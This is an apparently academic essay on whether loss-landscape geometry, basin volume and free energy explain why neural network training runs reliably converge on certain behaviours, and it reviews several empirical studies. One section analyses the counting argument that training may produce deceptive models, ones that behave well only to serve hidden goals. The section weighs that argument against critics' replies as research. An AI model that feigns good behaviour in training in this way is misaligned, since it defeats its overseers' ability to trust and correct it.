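If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the sex ratio settles at one to one. If a daughter took 1.5 times the resources of a son, it would settle at three males for every two females. The final ratio depends on the resources each sex takes to raise, but not on the ratio the population started with.

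Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* quotes Sober's conclusion that an equilibrium explanation can succeed "in the face of considerable ignorance of the actual forces and initial conditions". How much ignorance is allowed depends on whether the equilibrium is global, so that the system reaches it from any start, or local, so that the system reaches it only from a certain range of starts, which the explanation then has to specify. Sober's diagram, which Pendergraft reproduces, shows a population with two types, each of which does better when it is rare. Every mixture moves towards the same balance, but a population of only one type stays as it is, so even this global equilibrium has exceptions.

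The network vwx has equilibria of both kinds. With very small steps, v + w changes at a rate of (1 − vw)(v + w), so its sign never changes and no run can cross the line v = −w. Each valley is therefore a local equilibrium, and to explain why a run ended in the north-eastern one, we need to know which side of the line it began on. But the network learns to return its input unchanged in both valleys, and to explain that, we only need to know that the run did not start exactly on the line. How much we need to know about a run's history depends on how finely we describe its outcome.

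### The argument for networks

The corresponding argument about a neural network has three premises:

1. Reliability: the behaviour appears in nearly all runs over a stated distribution of starting points.
2. Robustness: the behaviour survives changes to the path that training takes.
3. Landscape: some feature of the loss landscape accounts for the reliability and the robustness.

We can explain why the network has the behaviour without knowing which path the training run took, because a great many other paths would have ended in the same behaviour. The run still followed a particular path, and each step caused the next.

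The argument also depends on the training set-up. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* describes biological models as if-then statements about what happens in a system that meets certain conditions. The conditions in Fisher's model include random mating and differences between parents in their ratio of sons to daughters. The model does not show how often real populations meet these conditions. Similarly, a result about one architecture, data set and optimiser may not hold for others.

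### What counts as nearly all runs

Anyone who claims that networks reliably learn a behaviour has to specify a distribution of training runs and a grain, which is the level of detail at which two networks count as behaving alike. McCoy's BERT classifiers were highly consistent in their accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but not on pairs that swap subject and object. A grain can also be too coarse to be interesting. For example, every classifier gives some answer to every pair, which can be explained without a theory of the loss landscape.

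If results are spread over a continuous range, the share of runs that show a behaviour depends on where one draws the line between showing it and not showing it. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts this with networks that fall into a few distinct clusters. A line anywhere in the gap between two clusters gives the same count. A comment under the essay points out that the burden of proof is uneven. There is clear evidence that the details of training matter in some cases, but showing that they do not matter would require establishing that two networks are equivalent on practically all inputs. Specifying which behaviour to compare, and in how much detail, makes this more manageable, because the networks then need to agree only in that respect.

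Agreement among a few runs is weak evidence that exceptions are rare. If a share p of all runs are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an exception | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
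| 300 | 1% |

For large n, the bound is about 3/n. He and colleagues found no exceptions among 30 recurrent networks, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. Showing that exceptions occur in fewer than one run in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without an exception, which is feasible for a digit classifier but not for a large language model.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the runs came. McCoy's 100 classifiers, for example, differ in their classifying layers and data orders but all come from one pre-training run. For n = 1 the formula gives a bound of 95 per cent, so we can infer almost nothing from the experiment about how classifiers built on other pre-trained copies of BERT would behave. Pooling runs across model sizes can also mislead. The two PolyPythias runs that stood out are 4 per cent of all fifty, but 20 per cent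 of the ten at the largest size.

### Random starts and deliberate nudges

The robustness premise concerns path-dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. When path-dependence is low, the essay calls the final result "overdetermined". It describes two ways to test for path-dependence. One is to compare different runs, and the other is to check how well a run's state at its midpoint predicts how it will end. The two tests can give different answers. In one of the essay's diagrams, two runs develop different internal components and seem to have diverged for good, until a component that appears late in both runs replaces the earlier ones.

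In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one reader offered to bet that most current architectures show practically no path-dependence, because results replicate so well. Another was happy to take the other side. This reader argued that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ randomly initialised runs end up in the same attractor, a simple change to training can easily produce the rare outcome, which is about as unlikely by chance as guessing 50 coin tosses in a row.

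The reply's example, which readers could reproduce on a website, was a network with two layers of 500 units trained on a simple data set. Ordinary training led to one boundary between the classes, and training with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and so favours small weights, led to another. When the penalty applied only for about the first 100 steps, the network ended up with a boundary that lasted for at least 5,000 further steps of ordinary training. According to the reply, random initialisation would be incredibly unlikely to produce such a network.

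The reader who offered the bet agreed that a deliberate push could probably move a network to another attractor, but would not call this path-dependence, because the path hardly matters in normal training runs. A third participant suggested that path-dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours, and cited McCoy's experiment.

The two sides disagree mainly about which changes to the path should count. If the ridge in the earlier one-parameter landscape were at 9.999 instead of 8, only one random start in 10,000 would end to the right of it. But anyone who knew where the ridge was could start at 9.9995 and end to the right of it every time. The share of random starts that lead to a region depends on how the starts are distributed, and it doesn't measure how hard it is to reach that region on purpose.

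A deliberate nudge therefore does not refute an equilibrium explanation of ordinary runs. A breeder could remove every animal of one type from Sober's mixed population, and the population would then stay at the other extreme. The balance would still explain what happens in populations without such intervention. But reliability over seeds does not show that developers cannot change a behaviour, or that it will survive a modest change of procedure. The L1 penalty example shows how easily a team could change a behaviour by accident, since penalties on the weights are common and a team might use one early in training for unrelated reasons. If the stated distribution includes such set-ups, their results count as ordinary exceptions.

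Interventions of different strengths would also reveal more about the landscape than random starts do. According to the essay, if there are stable clusters of solutions, a weak intervention in the middle of training should fade almost completely, while one strong enough to push the network over a ridge should last until the end. To test this on the ten classifiers, the team could add a block of pairs in which word overlap gives the wrong answer, vary the length of the block, and then return to ordinary data. If there were a sharp threshold in block length below which nearly all the networks went back to word overlap, that would support the robustness premise and show how far it extends. If the final share of networks that rely on word overlap fell steadily as the blocks got longer, starting with the shortest, the premise would fail for this kind of change.

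### Similar scores without a common solution

Training runs can also be reliable and robust even if no region of the landscape attracts them all. According to the essay *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, similar losses across seeds result from the law of large numbers and do not show that training finds the best weights. A network could learn many small structures, each with a certain probability, and its loss would be roughly the sum of their contributions.

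Suppose there are 10,000 such structures, all of which lower the loss equally, and each run learns each one independently with probability 0.7. The average run learns 7,000, with a standard deviation of about 46, so the runs' losses will be nearly identical. But the runs have not converged on the same solution, since any two will share only about 4,900 structures and each will have about 2,100 that the other lacks. A behaviour that depends on a single structure will appear in 70 per cent of runs, even though the total number learned barely varies.

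This fits the contrast in McCoy's results between ordinary and swapped pairs. But the model with equal probabilities is too simple for PolyPythias. If each structure corresponded to one test question, independent runs would agree on individual questions no more than chance predicts. Agreement between the real runs was about halfway between chance and perfect. Some things must therefore be much easier to learn than others, and averaging alone doesn't explain which.

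The averaging account is a kind of robustness explanation, because it shows that nearly any path would have led to about the same loss. But it challenges the landscape premise, at least if the landscape feature is one large region. It is most convincing for overall scores. A narrow behaviour that nearly all runs share, such as reliance on word overlap, may not have many independent parts to average over, and something has to make that behaviour likely in each run.

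*a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* explains robustness by the routes that lead to a structure. It compares two craters that look the same near the bottom, one isolated and the other at the end of a long valley. Far more starting points lead to the crater with the valley. A network has such a valley if training can build a structure step by step, with each step lowering the loss. An isolated crater requires many parameters to be right at once. If there are 20 of them, and only a tenth of each parameter's range leads to the crater, training will reach it from only one start in 10²⁰. As evidence that training misses good solutions, the essay cites experiments in which researchers find a small subnetwork inside a trained network, delete the rest, and retrain the subnetwork from a new initialisation. It apparently then does much worse than it could.

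This objection applies to explanations based only on a solution's immediate surroundings. Valleys are also part of the landscape, so an explanation based on them would still be geometric. In a response that the essay reproduces, the mathematician Simon-Pepin Lehalleur takes the essay's position to be that the weights depend strongly on the path of training, while the function depends on it very little. He expects landscape geometry to control how structures develop. In the example with 10,000 structures, though, whether the functions differ depends on how finely we compare them. They have nearly the same average loss, but they may answer thousands of individual questions differently.

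We can test the landscape premise the same way as Fisher's account, by changing the feature that is supposed to matter. If the resources needed to raise a son relative to a daughter change, the equilibrium sex ratio should move to the value the formula predicts. If reliance on word overlap is common because the data make the overlap region easy to reach, then adding training pairs that contradict the overlap rule should lower the share of networks that rely on it. A good theory of the landscape would predict the size of that drop before anyone trains the networks.

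### Whether robustness explains anything

The most damaging objection is that the explanation may only restate what it is meant to explain. A region's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends in that region. Saying that nine tenths of runs rely on word overlap because the overlap region has a large basin therefore amounts to saying that most runs end there because most runs end there. Pendergraft makes a similar point, drawing on the philosopher Michael Strevens, who criticises "black box" explanations that attribute an effect only to a capacity to produce it. An equilibrium explanation would be trivial if it named only the final state and the range of starting points, and added that the system somehow gets from one to the other.

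The explanation avoids this problem if it cites something we can establish without counting where runs end. Fisher's account does, because the rarer sex's advantage follows from every offspring having one father and one mother. The explanation for the vwx network does too, because the formula for v + w shows why no run crosses the dividing line. For a large network, the candidates include the volume of a low-loss region, its learning coefficient and the presence of valleys that lead to it. Any of these might fail to predict where training ends, so a claim that one of them does is more than a restatement.

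Another question is whether such explanations are causal. Sober thought they are not, because they cover many possible routes without identifying the actual one. Pendergraft quotes him as saying that "disjunctions of causal scenarios will sometimes fail to say what the cause is". Pendergraft accepts that an explanation need not trace the actual process, but still requires information about the causal factors that influenced the outcome. He thinks Fisher's account meets this requirement because, although it leaves out the starting ratio, it describes how selection acts at each ratio. He also cites Strevens's example of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin from any point on the rim. The explanation describes the ball's actual descent, but so abstractly that the description also fits every other possible descent.

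In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik reaches a similar view by asking what would have changed the outcome. Her coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in a room at 70 degrees. It would have ended up warmer in a warmer room, but not if it had only started out hotter. Potochnik follows the philosophers James Woodward and Jaakko Kuorikoski in counting this kind of dependence as causal in a broad sense. She adds that the explanation has an advantage over a detailed account of evaporation and heat flow because it shows how widely the dependence holds. It also explains why yesterday's cold tea reached room temperature.

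Not everyone accepts this. Rice argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2013) that many optimality models in biology explain through an equilibrium but are too idealised to represent the causes accurately. *Optimality Explanations* describes another reading, in which such a model is a "censored" causal explanation that deliberately omits some causes to isolate one part of the process. Clarke warns in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail* that philosophers who praise abstract explanations mean four different things by "abstract", so omitting detail is not an advantage in itself.

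Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* proposes explaining machine learning models without appealing to causes. He regards a trained model as a mathematical object, separate from its computer implementation. The function it computes still depends on the training data, optimiser, architecture and initialisation, in the sense that other choices could have led to another function, and he thinks this dependence is enough for an explanation. A causal reading seems natural too, since training runs are physical processes on real computers. For the ten classifiers, it matters little whether the explanation is called causal. Either way, it has to show which changes would have altered the behaviour. The equilibrium explanation claims that a different architecture or data set might have altered it, but that a different initialisation probably would not.

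The remaining objection is that facts about thousands of runs explain why networks of this type usually rely on word overlap, but not why run 3 does. The basic idea of Potochnik's test of adequacy is that an explanation should make an event roughly as probable as the event's full causal history does. If we knew every random choice in run 3, we could repeat the run and be practically certain of the result, whereas the landscape and the distribution of starts alone give word overlap a probability of about 0.9. That is close enough to explain run 3, though imperfectly. The landscape does not explain why run 10 learned word order, because it gives that result a probability of only 0.1.

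The explanation also depends on what we compare run 3 with. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that a question about machine learning can involve a contrast between models or data sets as well as between inputs. The landscape can explain why run 3 learned word overlap instead of word order. But runs 3 and 10 had the same landscape, so the explanation of why run 3 learned word overlap when run 10 did not must be something that differed between them.

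Potochnik also argues that one cannot simply merge an account of structure with an account of the process. Her example is the Harris sparrow, whose flocks contain dark and pale birds. Dark birds get more food but risk injury in fights with each other, while pale birds get less food but avoid the fights. At a certain mixture, both do equally well, which explains why the variation persists. A developmental biologist might explain the same variation by how genes and environment affect feather colour. Neither account contains the other or makes it unnecessary.

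### Replaying the run

A historical explanation cites the particular sequence of events that produced an outcome, and it is informative to the extent that other events would have produced a different outcome. Saphra gives such an explanation when she traces a kind of neuron to an early stage of training. Biologists have long argued about how much of evolution needs a historical explanation.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit about 500 million years old, and replaying it. He thought that different species would survive each time and that nothing like humans would probably appear. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that separate lineages repeatedly evolve similar solutions. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, independently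 evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Their dispute is partly about how finely to compare outcomes, since the two kinds of eye share an overall design but differ in how the retina is wired.

The philosopher John Beatty noted in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould's thought experiment combines two ideas: that the same starting conditions could lead to different outcomes, and that the outcome depends on what happened earlier, so a small change in the past would have altered it. A historical explanation needs the second idea, because earlier events would explain little if outcomes varied at random whatever came before.

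Researchers can replay a training run, which they cannot do with the history of life. They can load a checkpoint, continue training many times with new data orders, and count how often the final behaviour matches that of the original run. Frankle's experiments replayed training in this way, but they tested whether the finished copies were linearly connected, not whether they behaved alike.

Suppose the team restarts run 10 of the ten classifiers from its initialisation 100 times, each time with a new data order, and 10 of the copies learn word order. When the team restarts it 100 times from the checkpoint at step 300, 12 copies learn word order, and from the checkpoint at step 400, 95 do. Something between those two checkpoints made word order likely, and to explain run 10 the team would have to identify it. If 95 copies had learned word order even when restarted from the initialisation,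 the cause would lie in the starting parameters, and the order of the data would hardly matter. If the number had stayed near 10 until the last few steps, the outcome would have depended on chance for most of the run, and no early event would explain it.

For run 3, an equilibrium explanation predicts that about 90 in 100 copies will rely on word overlap even when training restarts from the beginning, whether or not the initialisation and opening batches are changed. A large drop in that number after changing the opening batches would favour the historical explanation.

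Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Pendergraft places equilibrium explanations on a scale according to how much information they need about the starting point. A global equilibrium needs almost none, while a very local one needs the actual starting point, which makes the explanation largely historical. For the classifiers, we can measure what is left for history to explain as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the outcome given the landscape. This is about 0.15 bits for run 3 and about 3.3 bits for run 10. In the exchange about nudges, the outcome that random initialisation would produce once in 10¹⁵ runs comes to about 50 bits, and nearly all of the explanation is that someone applied a penalty for the first 100 steps.

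## Whether the largest region is the one that training finds

To explain why nine runs in ten rely on word overlap, we need a feature of the landscape that we can measure without counting where runs end. Volume is the candidate that researchers have tested most. The argument from volume has two premises:

1. Volume: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that produce one kind of behaviour fill most of the space.
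2. Sampling: gradient descent ends in each region about as often as the region's share of that space would suggest.

If the volume premise and the sampling premise are both true, most runs learn the behaviour. Chiang and colleagues proposed this explanation for good performance on new data in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022) and called it the "volume hypothesis". The volume premise can be true when the sampling premise is false. In the landscape with the ridge at 8, the broad floor has 91 per cent of the low-loss width, but only 20 per cent of runs end there.

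### Why some functions fill more of the space

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If we draw the parameters at random, the probability P(f) of getting the function f is the share of parameter volume that produces f, weighted by the distribution we draw from.

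A single unit with two inputs is small enough to work this out exactly. Let each input be 0 or 1, and let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs, so there are 16 possible functions. If w₁, w₂ and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the functions have these shares of the volume:

| Function | Share of the volume for each |
|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 13/48, or 27% |
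| Ten functions such as "x₁" and "x₁ or x₂" | 2/48, or 4.2% |
| "x₁ and x₂"; its opposite | 1/48, or 2.1% |
| "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂"; its opposite | 0 |

Training data rule out some functions but leave the proportions among the others unchanged. For a function f that fits the data S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total share of all functions that fit. Suppose the data show that (0, 0) and (1, 0) should both give 0. Four functions fit, and "always 0" is only one of them, but it has 13/18, or 72 per cent, of the volume that they share.

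Larger networks also favour simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) found that the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the functions take longer to describe, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Mingard and others (2025) found a similar decline with several measures of complexity. When they changed the networks so that random parameters gave more chaotic functions, the bias weakened and generalisation got worse.

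*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports a similar test of where the bias comes from. Networks with random weights that fit the training data still generalised under a different loss function, but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. The paper concludes that "loss landscapes" is a slightly misleading name for the explanation, because the way the parameters encode functions matters more than the loss.

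Redundancy is one reason simple functions take up so much of parameter space. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider drawing the parameters of a network with D layers of W rectified linear units uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples to a chosen precision. If a smaller network with d layers of w units can reproduce the true function, the large random network is, with high probability, wrong on at most a fraction of about wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 100,000, while the large network has about 10 million parameters.

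The proof embeds the small network in the large one. Roughly, w units in each layer reproduce the small network and take almost no input from the other units. This fixes about wW weights per layer to within a small margin, or 0.5 per cent of the weights in this example, and leaves the rest almost free. The theorem also covers data with wrong labels, but if a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is about Wε. With W = 1,000 and one label in a hundred wrong, the bound is 10, and any bound above 1 is uninformative. Madhow and Wang chose random drawing because it is the "dumbest possible" learning rule, so their result supports the volume premise but doesn't settle the sampling premise.

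The volume of the true function also affects how many examples are needed before it outweighs the poor networks that fit them. Suppose the true function occupies a share p of the parameter space. A network that gets more than 10 per cent of inputs wrong fits n random examples with probability below 0.9ⁿ, so on average the poor networks that still fit occupy less than 0.9ⁿ of the space. If p is one in a million, 160 examples reduce this to less than 5 per cent of p. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this takes about 21,900 examples. Simple functions have a larger p, so they need fewer examples.

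This reasoning applies only to inputs from the same source as the training examples. A sentence-pair classifier that relies on word overlap makes few mistakes on ordinary pairs, so training on these pairs hardly reduces its volume, however it classifies swapped pairs. Simplicity can also favour the wrong function. In the two-input example, if the correct function is "x₁ and x₂", only 1/18 of the volume that fits the two training examples computes it.

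### Counting arguments about deceptive AI

One dispute in AI safety depends on the difference between counting functions and measuring volume. Some researchers have argued that training is likely to produce a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. They reason that a great many goals could lead a model to do this, while few would make it behave well for its own sake, so a model that behaves well in training is probably deceptive.

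Critics reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. Mingard and colleagues tested networks on sets of 100 images in two classes, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways. A large enough network could fit the training data and produce any of these labellings. More than half of them contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer, yet the trained networks made about two errors on average.

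Defenders of the counting argument can answer that we should count parameter settings instead of functions. That makes it a proper volume argument, but the conclusion no longer follows from the number of possible goals. In the example with two inputs, three of the four functions that fit are something other than "always 0", yet together they have only 28 per cent of the volume. A million deceptive functions could likewise have less total volume than one honest function, or they could have more. To find out, we would need some way to identify deceptive functions other than by their behaviour in training, where honest and deceptive models both behave well. The critics' reply therefore removes a reason to expect deception but gives no reason to think it unlikely. Either side would also need the sampling premise to conclude anything about trained models.

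### How the amount of data changes the balance

So far, we have treated each parameter setting as either fitting the data or not. In practice, one region may have a slightly lower loss while another is much larger. Bayesian statistics accounts for both loss and size by giving each setting a weight proportional to e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss per example. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that sampling parameters by this rule reaches each local minimum with probability proportional to the total weight around it.

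To estimate the weight of a whole region, let L now stand for the lowest loss in it. A setting whose average loss is 1/n higher has a total loss one unit higher over n examples, so its weight is smaller by a factor of e. Settings far above that hardly count. The weight of the region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of the settings within 1/n of its lowest loss. That volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, if we ignore logarithmic corrections. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the free energy of the region:

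F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest F has the most weight. The loss term grows in proportion to n, but the volume term grows only in proportion to log n, so a large region can have the most weight when data are scarce and less weight than a more accurate region when data are plentiful.

Suppose a simple region has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and an accurate one has L = 0.01 and λ = 15. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, which happens near n = 9,100.

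| Examples | F of the simple region | F of the accurate region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 113.6 |
| 5,000 | 142.6 | 177.8 |
| 9,100 | 227.6 | 227.7 |
| 20,000 | 449.5 | 348.6 |

The change is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on F. The accurate region has about 1 per cent of the combined weight at 8,600 examples and 99 per cent at 9,640. The formula gives only a rough crossing point, because it leaves out the constant in front of each volume. If that constant were a billion times larger for the accurate region, its F would be lower by about 21, and the crossing would move to about 6,750 examples.

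For the ten classifiers, the overlap region might be the simple one, with a smaller λ but a few more mistakes on ordinary pairs. If so, the volume argument implies that networks will learn word overlap from small training sets and word order from large ones. A claim about which behaviour fills most of the space is therefore incomplete without the amount of data.

The formula describes a Bayesian sampler, not gradient descent. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* points out that the equation for stochastic gradient descent is almost the same as the one for such a sampler. The two would match if the noise from small batches were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in the landscape, and had the right overall strength. Real networks aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions, so the claim that training acts like a Bayesian sampler needs its own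 evidence.

### Comparing good and bad solutions

The early evidence came from comparing solutions that generalise well with those that don't. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) claimed that the basins of attraction of good solutions are so much larger than those of bad ones that a random start almost surely leads to a good one. They trained two image classifiers with four kinds of random initialisation, six runs each. Average test accuracy was about 99 per cent on handwritten digits and between 79 and 85 per cent on small colour photographs, depending on the initialisation.

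Wu and colleagues had to add an "attack set" of images with deliberately wrong labels to find bad solutions. The resulting networks still classified all the original training images correctly but did much worse on new ones, and the loss curved much more steeply around them. Wu and colleagues used this curvature to estimate the size of the basin of attraction, reasoning that a large basin often has a flat valley at the bottom. But this estimate relies on the sampling premise, that the regions that attract most runs are also flat and large in volume, so the curvature measurements cannot support that premise. The measure also failed to separate solutions with similar test accuracy, and they called it only a rough estimate.

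Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, showed that solutions that generalise badly can lie close to the path training takes. They trained a small network to separate two interleaved spirals, then started new searches from points along its path, this time rewarding wrong answers on extra data. Near every one of these points, the search found a network that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent. On a harder image task, networks trained with 13 optimisers, two of which did not use gradients, all generalised far better than a linear model of similar size.

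Huang and colleagues then estimated the volumes of the basins around solutions for a classifier of house numbers. One solution had a test accuracy of 97.1 per cent and another 28.2 per cent, though both classified every training image correctly. The researchers measured how far the loss stayed below 0.1 in 3,000 random directions, and concluded that the basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

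Even a ratio this large doesn't establish the volume premise, because it compares individual basins, while the premise compares the total volume of all the good basins with that of all the bad ones. The house-number test set has about 26,000 images and ten classes, so there are about 10^26,000 ways to label it, nearly all of them bad. If each bad labelling had a single basin 10^10,000 times smaller than the good one, the bad basins would still fill almost all of the space. Ruling this out requires sampling from the whole set of networks that fit the data.

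### Comparing training with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues compared how often training finds a function with how often that function appears among random networks that fit the training data. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 training images, and recorded its answers to 100 test images after each run. They counted each distinct list of answers as one function. The share of runs that end in a function measures the size of its basin of attraction. They estimated how often each function would appear among the random networks using a Gaussian process, which models random networks with infinitely wide layers.

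The two distributions agreed closely. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the random sample, and each function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for training and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Results were similar with other optimisers, with a convolutional network for pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network for film reviews. This is the strongest direct support for the sampling premise, and it compares individual answers, a finer measure of behaviour than accuracy.

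One reason for caution is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones may behave differently. Another is that part of the agreement may come from the images, since an ambiguous digit is hard for most methods. Mingard and colleagues found that each test image had its own probability of misclassification, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods that often misclassify the same images will therefore also agree on whole lists of answers.

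Chiang and colleagues sampled networks of finite width by "guess and check", redrawing all the parameters at random until the network classified every training image correctly. After adjusting the loss for the size of the weights, they compared the successful guesses with trained networks of similar loss and found similar test accuracy. They concluded that the optimiser has only a secondary influence on generalisation.

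Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the similarity to the initial weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guess and check gave an average test accuracy of 82.8 per cent. Stochastic gradient descent gave 83.6 per cent from the initialisation that Chiang and colleagues used, but 96.3 per cent from a standard one with smaller weights.

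In a rectified network, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number multiplies all the outputs by the same number, which doesn't change the predicted class. So the scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, but it does affect training. With very large weights, the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies all the training images correctly. The gradient is then almost zero, so training stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary away from those images.

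Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check. These already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Networks that generalise very well therefore occupy only a small part of the parameter space that fits these 16 images, yet training finds them. For accuracy above 95 per cent, both premises fail in this experiment. Volume still explains much of the improvement over chance, because guessing the class would give 50 per cent accuracy, while the typical random network that fits the training images reaches 83 per cent and training reaches 96 per cent.

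The effects of network size also suggest that both the optimiser and the architecture matter. Widening the layers improved trained networks but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and it either harmed trained networks or failed to improve them. They attribute this to the architecture.

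These experiments are still far from ordinary training. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. With two classes, a random labelling matches 16 images once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

### Estimating volume with larger data sets

Methods from statistical physics can find networks that random guessing would practically never produce. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) defines a network state's entropy as the logarithm of its volume in parameter space. For a small network that had to separate spirals, among the states with very low training loss, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy.

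Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to several tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; journal version 2026). They simulated the parameters as moving particles and estimated the volume for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the states with the most volume generally performed at least as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

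These results support the volume premise but count against the sampling premise. If training sampled regions in proportion to their volume, it would do as well as the typical state, but it often did worse. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass. On the tasks it examines, optimisers can settle too quickly and get trapped in solutions that do not generalise. Peleg and Hein found a departure in the other direction, with training doing better than the typical network.

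Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, because Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues used far more. They tested 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which have ten classes each. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. The basic network had 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks, and volume is the number of networks of a given kind. Restricting the weights also avoids the problem of rescaling.

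They used the Wang–Landau method, which estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and find the new network's A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1.
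5. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue until it is almost exactly 1.

A common kind of network soon gets a high estimate, which pushes the walk towards rarer kinds. Once the walk visits every kind about equally often, the estimates reflect how common each kind is. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies among several walks that periodically exchanged networks. The longest computation took 645 hours.

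The networks that classified all the training images correctly were tightly clustered around one test accuracy, and the clustering became tighter as the amount of data grew. A network chosen at random from them would almost certainly be close to that accuracy. The table gives that accuracy, followed by the average accuracies for gradient descent on the whole training set and for stochastic gradient descent, all in per cent.

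| Images and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
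| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Trained networks beat the typical fitting network in every case. For the basic network on MNIST, full gradient descent's lead fell from 30.2 percentage points at 30 images to 13.5 at 600. All twelve leads narrowed between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight narrowed and four widened, but three of those four widened by only about a point, which is small compared with the variation between runs. At 600 images the leads still ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points.

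Pakman and colleagues think this probably resolves the conflict, with the optimiser mattering most when data are scarce and volume mattering more as data accumulate. The error rates support this less clearly. On MNIST, the typical basic network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by full gradient descent at 30 images, and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Percentage-point gaps tend to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, so part of the narrowing on MNIST may be weak evidence of how closely training follows volume.

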